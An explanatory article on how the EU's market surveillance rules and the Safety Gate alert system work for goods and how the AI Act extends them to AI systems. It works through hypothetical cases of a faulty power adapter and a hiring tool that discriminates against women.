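# The EU Market Surveillance Regulation and Safety Gate as enforcement machinery for the AI Act

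## How the EU finds and removes unsafe goods: the system built from 2001

Market surveillance means checking products that are already on sale. In the European Union (EU), national authorities inspect goods, test samples and order companies to repair, withdraw or recall products that break EU rules or endanger people. The authorities warn each other through Safety Gate, a rapid-alert system run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The alerts usually concern toys, cosmetics, machines and electrical goods, but the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, relies on the same authorities for much of its enforcement.

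The European Commission traces the alert system to the General Product Safety Directive of 2001. Authorities from every EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway have taken part since 2003. For most of that time, the system was called RAPEX. The EU later added a common model for product laws in 2008, a regulation on the authorities' powers in 2019 and a new general law on product safety in 2023.

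### Duties before sale, checks afterwards

The 2008 model is called the New Legislative Framework. A product law on this model sets "essential requirements", for example that an electrical appliance must not give its user a shock, and leaves the technical detail to standards written by European standards bodies. The manufacturer assesses the product against the requirements before selling it, usually alone but with an independent testing body for some riskier goods. The manufacturer also draws up technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. No public authority approves the product at this stage.

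Goods reach the shops quickly this way, but a careless or false declaration comes to light only if somebody checks later. The Commission found another limit when it evaluated the framework in 2022. *European product act*, David Ashton's 2026 briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains that the model concentrates on when a product first reaches the market, whereas a repaired or recycled product may need a fresh assessment.

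The Market Surveillance Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), sets the rules for the later checks. An annex lists EU laws on particular kinds of goods, and the regulation applies to whatever those laws cover. It does not define "product" itself. The General Product Safety Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), defines the term for consumer goods as "any item, whether or not it is interconnected to other items", that a business supplies and that consumers are meant or likely to use.

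"Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product on the EU market in the course of business, whether or not the recipient pays. An online offer counts as supply if the seller directs its activities to an EU country. Duties fall on "economic operators", who include manufacturers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives (who act in the EU under a written mandate from the manufacturer) and fulfilment service providers (who store, pack or dispatch other firms' goods).

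That last category matters because a national authority can do little to a seller on another continent. Nobody may place listed products such as toys, machinery and electrical equipment on the market unless an economic operator in the EU is responsible for them. This operator can be the manufacturer, the importer or an authorised representative, or the fulfilment service provider if none of those is in the EU. The operator keeps the declaration of conformity, supplies documents on request, tells the authorities about risks and makes sure they are corrected. Its name and postal address must appear on the product, its packaging, the parcel or an accompanying document.

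### What the authorities can do

Each country designates one or more market surveillance authorities and must give them enough staff and money. The authorities decide what to check based on risk, considering the hazards of a product type, a company's record, complaints and press reports. They check documents first, then physically inspect products and test them in laboratories where appropriate.

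Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation lists the powers that every EU country must give its market surveillance authorities. Authorities can require a company to hand over documents, specifications and data, and to give access to a product's embedded software where they need it to judge compliance. They can ask who supplied the product, how many units are on the market and which other models share its technical features. They can inspect business premises unannounced. They can also buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The cover identity prevents the seller from picking out a good sample.

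Authorities have narrower powers over websites. They can demand that content about a product be taken down or carry a warning only if nothing else will eliminate a serious risk. If that fails, they can require an internet service to restrict access to the site. Countries may also make their authorities go to court before using any of these powers, so an inspection may need a judge's approval in some countries but not in others.

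Under Article 16, an authority must act if a product is liable to harm users in normal or foreseeable use, or if it does not conform to the law. Statistics on non-compliant products can therefore include harmless ones with a missing label. Unless the matter is urgent, the authority gives the company at least ten working days to respond before telling it to fix the problem by a deadline. The company may have to repair the product, warn users, destroy stock, withdraw the product from the supply chain or recall it from the people who have it. If the company does nothing, the authority must itself have the product withdrawn or recalled, or restrict its sale.

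Article 19 gives authorities less choice when a product presents a serious risk, meaning one that calls for rapid intervention even if its effects are not immediate. The authority must ban the product, or have it withdrawn or recalled if no other measure would work, and notify the Commission immediately. A risk does not count as serious just because a safer competing product exists.

### Customs and the shared case files

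Customs officers, or whichever authority a country has put in charge, can also stop goods from outside the EU at the border. They suspend a product's release if its papers are missing or doubtful, its CE marking is false or misleading, it lacks the name of a responsible operator where the law requires one, or they suspect any other breach. They then notify the market surveillance authority, which has four working days to ask them to keep holding the goods. If it does not ask, and the other customs formalities are in order, customs releases the goods, but release does not prove conformity. If the authority finds a serious risk, customs refuses entry and records a "Dangerous product" notice in its data system. The officers' risk analysis was based on a customs code from 2013. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026) replaced that code in September 2026 and also establishes an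 EU customs authority.

After an in-depth check, an authority enters its test reports, the measures it took, the company's corrective action and any available injury reports into a database called the Information and Communication System on Market Surveillance (ICSMS). Authorities in other countries can use this evidence without further formality. Once one authority has found a product non-compliant, the others must presume that it is, unless their own investigation shows otherwise. An authority that cannot get information in another country can ask its counterpart there, which has 30 days to supply it and can refuse only on limited grounds.

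ICSMS stores case files, and Safety Gate sends out alerts about unsafe goods. The two systems are linked, so an inspector can start a draft alert from a case file without typing everything twice.

### From a faulty adapter to a Europe-wide alert

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Finland complains to the national authority that her laptop's power adapter gave her a shock. The authority buys three of these adapters on an online marketplace under a cover identity. Its laboratory finds that the mains and low-voltage sides of the circuit are too close together, so mains current can reach the metal plug the user handles. The packaging names an authorised representative in the Netherlands, who must produce the declaration of conformity and make the technical documentation available.

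The authority now grades the risk, using the method in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024). It writes down a harm scenario, a chain of three to five steps that leads from the defect to an injury by the shortest path. It classes the injury on a scale from 1, where first aid is enough, to 4, where the injury could kill or cause lasting disability. Then it estimates the probability of each step and multiplies. Suppose the insulation fails in 1 adapter in 20, the user touches the live plug in 1 such case in 5, and 1 such shock in 50 is fatal:

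1/20 × 1/5 × 1/50 = 1/5,000

The authority looks up the result in a grid.

| Probability over the product's lifetime | 1: minor | 2: moderate | 3: severe | 4: life-threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | high | serious | serious | serious |
| 1/10 to 1/2 | medium | serious | serious | serious |
| 1/100 to 1/10 | medium | serious | serious | serious |
| 1/1,000 to 1/100 | low | high | serious | serious |
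| 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 | low | medium | high | serious |
| 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 | low | low | medium | high |
| 1/1,000,000 to 1/100,000 | low | low | low | medium |
| Below 1/1,000,000 | low | low | low | low |

A fatal injury with a probability of 1 in 5,000 is a serious risk, but this rating depends heavily on the assessor's estimates. If the assessor thought that only 1 shock in 500 would kill, the overall probability would be 1 in 50,000, the risk would be "high" rather than "serious", and an alert through Safety Gate would be optional. If there are several scenarios, the highest risk level counts.

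For this adapter, the authority can skip the risk calculation. Based on long experience, the Commission's rules presume a serious risk for certain products. These include electrical products with defective components that can cause a shock or a fire, toys for children under three with small parts that come loose, and products that contain a banned chemical.

After hearing the representative, the authority bans the adapter and orders its withdrawal and recall. It also orders the marketplace to remove the listing within two working days. The alert must follow within four working days of the measure. Finland's Safety Gate contact point checks that the file is complete and that nobody has already notified the same adapter. The file includes photographs, model and batch numbers, test results, the supply chain and the measure itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation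 (EU) 2024/2639* (2024) sets out the contact point's tasks.

The Commission then has four working days after receiving a complete notification to check it. It can ask for corrections or change the type of alert, but it does not retest the adapter. It accepts no liability for the accuracy of the information national authorities send. Once it validates the alert, the other countries receive it and a summary appears on the public Safety Gate portal.

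Authorities in other countries look for the adapter on their own markets. If they find it and order a withdrawal, they have four working days to report this. They also report when a specific search finds nothing. If they find the adapter but leave it on sale, they have to explain why. The alert also reaches border authorities, who can look out for the next shipment.

The deadlines for alerts all start when the authority takes the measure, so they don't limit how long the complaint, the purchase and the laboratory test take, and the adapter may well stay on sale during that time. A country can warn the others of a measure it is still planning if the danger is urgent enough.

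### What changed in 2023, and what Safety Gate leaves out

The General Product Safety Regulation replaced the 2001 directive on 13 December 2024. Previously, only listed product types needed a responsible operator in the EU, and the regulation extended this requirement to the other consumer goods it covers. Manufacturers must report accidents that kill or seriously harm someone. Online marketplaces must register on the Safety Gate portal, name a contact point for the authorities and deal with safety notices within three working days. Businesses that recall a product must offer consumers a remedy. When authorities judge whether a product is safe, they may now have to consider its cybersecurity and its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities".

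The General Product Safety Regulation does not cover some goods, including food, animal feed, medicines, plant protection products and antiques. Food and feed have their own alert system, the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed, and medicines and medical devices have separate channels for reporting problems. Safety Gate takes alerts about professional equipment as well as consumer goods, and about harm to interests such as the environment or public security where a product law protects them. For such harms, the European Commission offers only a loose version of the four-point scale, from quickly reversible effects to large and irreversible ones, so assessors have much less guidance than they do for an electric shock.

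### How well it works

National authorities sent 4,671 alerts in 2025, 13% more than in 2024 and the most since the system began, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026). They also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, a rise of 35%. The European Commission takes these increases as a sign that the system is becoming more effective, but more alerts can also mean more dangerous goods, or more attention to defects that are easy to prove. Cosmetics made up 36% of the alerts, and almost eight in ten of those concerned a single banned fragrance, BMCHA, which therefore accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts.

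Some products stay on sale after an alert. The Commission's web crawler, which searches online shops for products already in Safety Gate, found more than 20,800 of them in 2025.

Authorities check few products relative to the size of the market. Ashton reports that they checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, which comes to some 46,000 products for a population of about 450 million. Customs made 387,588 checks at the border in 2025 and refused 58,391 items, figures that Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs* describes as stable compared with 2024. But imports had grown to nearly six billion items, so the rate fell from 203 checks per million items in 2022 to 65 in 2025.

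In a campaign from April to June 2025, customs and market surveillance authorities checked 20,000 toys and small electronic devices and found 55% non-compliant. Laboratories tested some of the products and found 84% of those tested dangerous. The Commission had chosen product types with a particular risk of non-compliance, and the checks concentrated on four sellers, which Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages* names as Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon, so the products were not a random sample of what Europeans buy.

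The 84% needs even more caution. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026), which announced the results, gives neither the number of products sent to laboratories nor the way officials picked them. If officials sent products that already looked suspect, a high failure rate would be expected. The figures are good evidence that inspectors who know where to look can easily find dangerous goods in this trade. They do not show what share of all toys, or even of all toys in small parcels, is dangerous.

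In its 2026 report on the single market, the Commission called market surveillance "insufficient". It also criticised "uneven national control performance" and "inefficient cooperation" between market surveillance and customs authorities, and it plans to revise the rules in a European Product Act. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, concluded in April 2026 that the problem is enforcement, not the regulation. Austria's results give that view some support. Under the same law as other member states, Austria refused one in every 5,146 imported items in 2025, a rate nearly 20 times the EU average, according to APA-OTS's *Österreichischer Zoll positives Beispiel für effektive Produktkontrollen* (2026). A different mix of imports may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that much depends on how thoroughly a country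 checks.

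## How the AI Act applied the system to AI systems, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and based it on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's model for laws on goods. Some AI was already part of regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The proposal extended the same treatment to software that no product law covered, such as programs that sort job applications or mark exams. Providers of high-risk AI systems would have much the same duties as manufacturers of goods and would answer to national authorities once their systems were on the market. Member states could assign this work to existing authorities. The EU adopted the law in 2024 with this design intact.

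### How an AI system became a product

The Market Surveillance Regulation gives authorities powers over "products" and "economic operators", and a program running on a distant server is not obviously a product. Article 74(1) of the AI Act resolves this by extending both terms. In the current wording, set out in the European Commission's *Article 74*, references to a product include all AI systems within the AI Act's scope, and references to an economic operator include the AI Act's operators. Authorities therefore have all the powers over AI systems that they have over goods, from document requests and unannounced inspections to bans and recalls. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's edition of the enforcement provisions, includes the recital explaining this step, under which the goods system should apply to AI "in its entirety".

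The change to "economic operator" matters as much as the change to "product". The AI Act's operators include deployers, so an authority can demand documents from an employer that only uses a hiring tool. Goods law gives authorities no comparable power over people who use a product such as a power adapter, because its economic operators do not include users.

The AI Act also widens the idea of risk. Under Article 79, an AI system presents a risk if it threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a system that injures nobody can still present a risk if it discriminates against some of the people it is used on. Recalling an AI system can mean disabling it, rather than getting an object back as with an adapter.

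### Who the authorities are

For AI in toys, lifts, medical devices and similar goods, the authority that already checks the product also checks the AI, unless the country picks another body and requires the two to coordinate. If the product's own law has an equally protective procedure for dangerous goods, the authority uses it. Cars, aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery are almost entirely outside this arrangement, because the EU intends to write AI requirements into the laws for those products.

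Financial supervisors check high-risk AI that banks and other regulated financial firms supply or use in direct connection with their financial services. That would cover a bank's credit scoring but probably not its hiring software. For high-risk AI in policing, migration, border control, courts and elections, countries must choose their data protection authority or a body that meets the same legal conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, also supervises their AI, except that of the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. Countries can choose any authority for most other uses on the high-risk list, including hiring and education.

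Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors independent testing bodies. Most missed the deadline. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, nine countries had designated both: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve had made partial progress, often with a bill before parliament, and six had designated neither. Germany's bill still had to pass both chambers, and Poland's had passed only the lower house.

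The nine member states chose very different authorities. Cyprus gave all the work to its communications commissioner, while Ireland spread it over 15 existing bodies. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency. Hungary appointed a government minister, although the AI Act requires authorities to act independently and impartially.

The Commission keeps its own list of contact points, one per country, in *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight of the 27 countries on it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written in the summer, still lists only eight, three of them awaiting a final national decision. The Commission's list understates progress because it omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, whose authorities existed in national law.

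A later survey probably errs in the other direction. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 72 bodies across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway in September and found that two thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators. But it treats the telecoms regulators of Austria and Belgium as those countries' main AI authorities, and neither had been given the job by June. The survey is therefore better evidence of which regulators countries plan to use than of which ones can open a case today.

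Denmark was one of the nine, but its designations did not cover the whole AI Act. A law in force since August 2025 named three authorities, led by the Agency for Digital Government. When the Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, nobody in Denmark had the task of supervising them. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that a bill to fill the gap had lapsed with the March election. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, pointed out that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

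The same agency was already working on the AI Act's bans. In September it announced that it had finished its first checks on prohibited practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). On 11 November the IT news site Computerworld reported that a bill for a new Danish AI law was ready (*Lovforslag klar*, 2026).

### What authorities can demand to see

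The AI Act adds powers that an inspector of goods would rarely need. Authorities can remotely carry out unannounced inspections and acquire, examine and reverse-engineer samples. For a cloud service, an inspector could open a customer account under a cover identity instead of buying a boxed product.

The provider of a high-risk AI system must also give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data sets it used to train, validate and test the system, but only as far as the authority's task requires. The provider can give this access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another.

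Source code has stronger protection. The authority must make a reasoned request, and it can get access only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements and has exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. For many modern systems this restriction may hinder authorities little, because a trained model's behaviour depends mostly on numerical parameters learned from data, and the code that runs the model may reveal nothing about a bias.

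Authorities must keep what they obtain confidential and delete it when they no longer need it. If they lack specialists, they can call on a panel of independent scientific experts, possibly for a fee.

Every EU country has named national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, to support enforcement of the AI Act. Since July 2026, their requests for documents on the high-risk uses listed in the Act have gone through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents don't show whether somebody's rights were infringed, the rights body can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

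### From suspicion to an EU-wide ban

Article 79 sets out what happens when an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk.

The authority first evaluates whether the system meets every AI Act requirement that applies to it. It pays particular attention to vulnerable groups, and it involves the bodies that protect fundamental rights if those rights are at risk. The law sets no deadline for this evaluation, which is likely to be the slowest part of a difficult case.

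If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, or less if a product law sets a shorter period. As with goods, the operator normally has at least ten working days to put its case before the authority issues the order. If the problem extends beyond the country, the authority tells the Commission and the other countries what it found and what it ordered. The operator must fix every affected system it has supplied in the EU.

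If an operator does not comply in time, the authority takes provisional measures. It bans or restricts the system on its national market, or has it withdrawn or recalled, and notifies the Commission and the other countries. The notice describes the system, its origin and supply chain, the risk, the measure and the operator's arguments. It also states whether the failure is a prohibited practice, a breach of the high-risk requirements or of the transparency duties, or a flaw in the technical standards the provider relied on.

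The other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and authorities across the EU must restrict the system on their own markets. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults both sides and must decide within six months of the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice (Article 81). Its decision binds every country if it upholds the measure; otherwise, the first country must lift the measure.

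Three further articles deal with cases that fit this pattern badly:

- Article 80 covers providers that have classified their own system as not high-risk. An authority that disagrees can reclassify it and order compliance, and it can fine a provider that chose the wrong class to escape the rules.
- Article 82 covers high-risk systems that obey the AI Act and are still dangerous. The authority can order the operator to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews the measure.
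- Article 83 covers formal faults such as a missing CE marking, declaration of conformity or database registration. If the provider doesn't put them right, the authority can take the system off the market.

### Serious incidents and Safety Gate

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened, so authorities do not have to discover every problem themselves. The duty follows the model of drug-safety monitoring, in which manufacturers keep reporting side effects after a medicine goes on sale because trials cannot reveal them all.

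A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The provider must then investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities.

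In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents, along with a reporting form, after missing its August deadline (*AI Act*, 2025). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the draft also covers overlaps between Article 73 and reporting duties in other EU laws. The Commission had still not published the final version in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

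After receiving a report of an AI incident, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures under Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which covers serious risks. It must also notify the Commission immediately under Article 20, "whether or not" it has acted. Article 20 notifications put national measures against serious risks into Safety Gate, so reported AI incidents should appear there too.

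The authority sends notices under Article 79 to the Commission and the other member states, but the article doesn't specify an alert system for sending them. A ban on an AI system reaches Safety Gate only if the authority also finds a serious risk. The results of an in-depth check belong in ICSMS, the database of case files, as they do for goods.

An authority may therefore ban an AI system without sending a Safety Gate alert, but must send a notice under the Safety Gate provision about an incident on which it has taken no action. Safety Gate alerts for goods normally describe a measure, and the AI Act does not explain what an alert without one should contain.

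### What authorities can enforce now

A rule in EU law "applies" from the day a regulator can enforce it, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. This can be years after the law enters into force. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates.

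| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Designation of authorities, most rules on penalties, duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 to 94, including the enforcement procedures; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
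| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The bans therefore applied for 18 months before Articles 74 and 79 did. In December 2026 an authority can act against prohibited practices and, for example, against a provider that hides the fact that its chatbot is a machine, but it cannot yet enforce the high-risk requirements. Incident reporting under Article 73 has formally applied since August, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

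### A hiring tool in 2028

In a hypothetical case, a small firm in Lithuania starts selling a cloud-hosted tool in January 2028. It reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The firm built it on another company's language model, and employers in Lithuania, Sweden and Italy use it.

Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the full duties apply. The firm is the provider and the employers are deployers. Because different companies made the model and the tool, the case belongs to a national authority rather than the Commission's AI Office. In Lithuania, that is the Communications Regulatory Authority.

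A rejected candidate who suspects that the tool marks women down can ask the employer to explain the tool's part in a decision that significantly affects her. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take her complaint into account when it plans its checks, but Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision on her own case.

The authority opens an account under a cover identity and submits 1,000 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair differ only in the first name and other signs of the candidate's sex. The tool ranks the man higher in 640 pairs. If sex made no difference, he would come out ahead in about 500, with a standard deviation of

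√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16

The result lies almost nine standard deviations above 500, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

This test shows that the tool treats women differently, but not why. The authority asks for the training data and finds that the firm tuned the tool on ten years of hiring decisions by companies that mostly chose men. The AI Act requires providers to examine such data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and the firm has no record of doing so. The authority has therefore found a breach without seeing any source code. If the data had looked balanced, the cause might have been in the underlying model. The authority would then have had to seek information from the model's maker and, if that failed, ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

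The firm gets ten working days to respond and then 15 to correct the tool. Unlike an adapter manufacturer, it could fix its product for every customer at once by retraining the ranking component and updating it on its own servers.

If the firm does nothing, the authority bans the tool in Lithuania on 3 April 2028 and notifies the Commission and the other countries. They have until 3 July to object. If Sweden objects, perhaps because its own test found no difference, the Commission has until 3 October to decide. Swedish and Italian employers may be able to keep using the tool during those months, unless their own authorities act sooner.

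Whether the case appears in Safety Gate depends on how it began. If the ranking breaches EU equality law, it is a serious incident, and the firm must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The authority must then notify the Commission under the Safety Gate provision. But a skewed ranking causes no visible accident, so a firm that never tests for bias may never learn that it has anything to report. If the case starts with the candidate's complaint, an alert depends on whether the authority considers the risk serious. The Commission's main scale for judging this covers injuries, from those needing first aid to those causing death, and doesn't cover harms such as losing a job interview.

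The outcome also depends on when the firm first sold the tool. If the first sale was in November 2027, the high-risk duties would apply only if the firm significantly changed the design after 2 December. The one exception is for tools intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could keep using the unchanged tool, and the candidate would have to rely on equality and data protection law.

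## Does the system fit software and cloud services? The dispute since 2021

Legal scholars questioned the use of goods law for AI within months of the Commission's proposal. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the proposal's wording to the 2008 decision behind the New Legislative Framework and noted that its main enforcers also came from product law. They approved of parts of the design, such as different rules for different levels of risk, but had "significant concern" about others, including the enforcement regime. The legislators kept the regime and added provisions that answer some of the objections.

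### Software that changes after the sale

A power adapter leaves the factory with a fixed circuit, so an inspector can learn a good deal about the rest of the batch by testing one. A hosted program may behave differently a week later because its provider updated it, it learned from new data or a customer configured it differently. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw customer configuration as a way round the draft AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, because a vendor could sell a general-purpose system, leave the customer to set it up for manipulation and deny intending that use.

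The AI Act deals with changes made after the first sale mainly through "substantial modification", defined in Article 3(23). A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The system then needs a new assessment. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and so does a company that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

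If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the provider can describe future changes in the technical documentation, and changes that stay within that description don't count as substantial.

For example, suppose the firm in the hypothetical Lithuanian case retrains its hiring tool every month on employers' latest decisions. The documentation could describe the retraining and set a limit for a test of 1,000 matched pairs of applications. The man may rank higher in at most 530 pairs, about two standard deviations above an even split. A result of 520 would be within the limit, but the 640 that the authority found would far exceed it, and the firm would have to assess the tool again.

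But providers of hiring tools carry out this assessment themselves, so the firm would decide whether a change was substantial and then assess its own work. It must also monitor the tool's performance, record changes and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The AI Act doesn't expressly require the firm to keep a working copy of every earlier version. An authority investigating a rejection from the previous spring might therefore have the records but not the version that produced the ranking.

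The firm also has a reason to describe its updates as minor, because a tool first sold before December 2027 loses its exemption if its design changes significantly. Under the AI Act's recitals, such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps using other software, make the line harder to draw. A recruitment agent might screen applications, rank candidates, hold first interviews by chat and draft the rejection emails. It can adjust to feedback and remember earlier cases without anyone releasing a new version. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts.

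On that reading, the AI Act covers software that keeps changing but rules out software whose changes the provider cannot track. In practice, it is hard to tell when ordinary adaptation becomes a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on changes in behaviour during use. They advise providers to start by listing an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The objection is therefore much weaker for planned updates, but not for gradual drift.

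### A service with no parcel and no sample

Border checks help with AI inside toys or medical devices, because customs officers can hold a shipment. When a company logs in to a hiring tool on a foreign server, no goods cross the border, so the authorities have to supervise hosted software without border checks.

Authorities can more easily do without a physical sample. An inspector with a customer account can run thousands of tests for the price of a subscription, whereas a laboratory has to buy each adapter and may destroy it. But unlike an adapter held as evidence, a cloud service stays under the provider's control, and a provider that recognises the inspector's account could show it a better-behaved version. Using a cover identity reduces this risk, and the authority can compare its results with the provider's logs and data.

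If the provider is outside the EU, the authority needs someone inside the EU to deal with. Article 22 of the AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk AI systems to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they offer the system there. The representative keeps the documents for ten years, supplies them on request and must give up the mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations. The duty to appoint a representative starts with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 for hiring tools. A foreign chatbot company with only transparency duties doesn't need a representative under Article 22.

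Experience with goods also suggests that a name and address in the EU may not be enough. Ashton reports that the European Economic and Social Committee recommended minimum quality criteria for representatives and a public database of them. Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden similarly asked for a database or registration system in their *Non-paper of FI, NL, PT, SE on the upcoming European Product Act* (2026).

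The authority could have access to a foreign hiring tool's website restricted only if discrimination counts as a serious risk.

It is simpler for the authority to order the employers who use the tool to stop, because they are deployers based in the EU. It can do this even if the provider never responds. This approach works for hiring, policing and education, where an organisation uses the system on other people, but not for an app that people use privately, since private users are not deployers.

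### Recalling something that nobody holds

A hosted program runs on its provider's servers, so customers have nothing to send back. Article 3(16) of the AI Act covers this case by defining a recall as any measure that aims to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. For the hiring tool, a withdrawal would prevent new customers from signing up, and a recall would cut off employers who already have accounts.

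The provider could do both from its own office in an afternoon. A recall of adapters depends on thousands of owners seeing the notice and acting on it, and some will keep using the adapter anyway. The provider's central control makes hosted software hard to sample reliably, but it also makes the software easier to recall than most goods.

The advantage disappears if customers run the software on their own computers. Unless the provider has built in a way to disable those copies, each employer has to stop using its copy, and the authority must find out who has one. Software that anyone can download and copy is even harder to recall.

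A national ban can also be awkward to apply to a shared service. The Lithuanian authority can ban the tool only in Lithuania, so the firm would have to block customers by location. Blocking an employer in Vilnius with its own account is easy, but what should happen is less clear if a parent company in Stockholm uses the tool to rank applicants for a job in Vilnius.

A recall also does not undo what the tool has already done. The AI Act gives a rejected candidate no remedy comparable to the repair, replacement or refund that a consumer can get for a recalled adapter.

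### Can Safety Gate grade discrimination?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the draft ban on manipulation because it applied only where a person was likely to suffer physical or psychological harm. They argued that harm can accumulate without any single event serious enough to cross a threshold, and that such harm is hard to prove. Their argument concerned manipulation, but discrimination in hiring is often similar, because each rejection looks ordinary and the bias is visible only across many applicants.

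An inspector who opens one faulty adapter may see that two parts of the circuit are too close together, but a single ranking of candidates doesn't show whether the tool that produced it discriminates. Testing the tool on matched pairs of candidates, who differ only in one characteristic such as sex, solves much of this problem. If the tool puts the man first in 64% of pairs, about 50 pairs are enough to put the expected result two standard deviations above an even split. If it does so in 52%, the inspector needs about 2,500. Both tests take little effort to run on software, but the inspector has to know which characteristic to vary.

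Grading the result with Safety Gate's risk method is more difficult. In the hypothetical test, men came out ahead in 640 pairs instead of about 500, so bias cost the woman the higher place in roughly 14% of pairs. Suppose that one such loss in ten also costs her an interview:

0.14 × 1/10 = 0.014, or about 1 in 71

At this probability, the Commission's grid gives a "medium" risk for a harm of severity 1 and a "serious" risk for severity 2 or above. The authority must send an alert for a serious risk but not for a medium one, so whether it must send one here depends on how severe it is to lose an interview. On the Commission's loose scale for harms other than injuries, level 1 covers effects that are quickly reversible. One assessor might choose level 1 because the candidate can apply for another job the next day. Another might choose level 2 because this job has gone to somebody else.

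The grid also asks for the probability of harm over the product's lifetime, which makes sense for an adapter with a few users. One hosted tool may rank everybody who applies to hundreds of employers. If it makes 500 comparisons like those in the test, and each is independent of the others, the probability that at least one woman loses an interview is

1 − (1 − 0.014)^500 ≈ 0.999

The same harm of severity 1 now rates "high" instead of "medium", even though the tool has not changed, only because the assessor counted the risk per tool instead of per applicant.

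So the method can be applied to discrimination, and there may even be better evidence for the probabilities than there is for a rare electric shock. But the method doesn't specify how severe the harm is or whose risk to count. Two authorities could therefore test the same tool, get the same figures and disagree about whether to warn the rest of Europe.

Under the law, an authority could reasonably decide that a tool that marks down thousands of women calls for rapid intervention and is therefore a serious risk. When a serious incident is reported, the authority need not decide whether the risk is serious, because it must notify the Commission in any case. For other cases, worked examples of harms to fundamental rights at each of the four risk levels would help more than a new formula.

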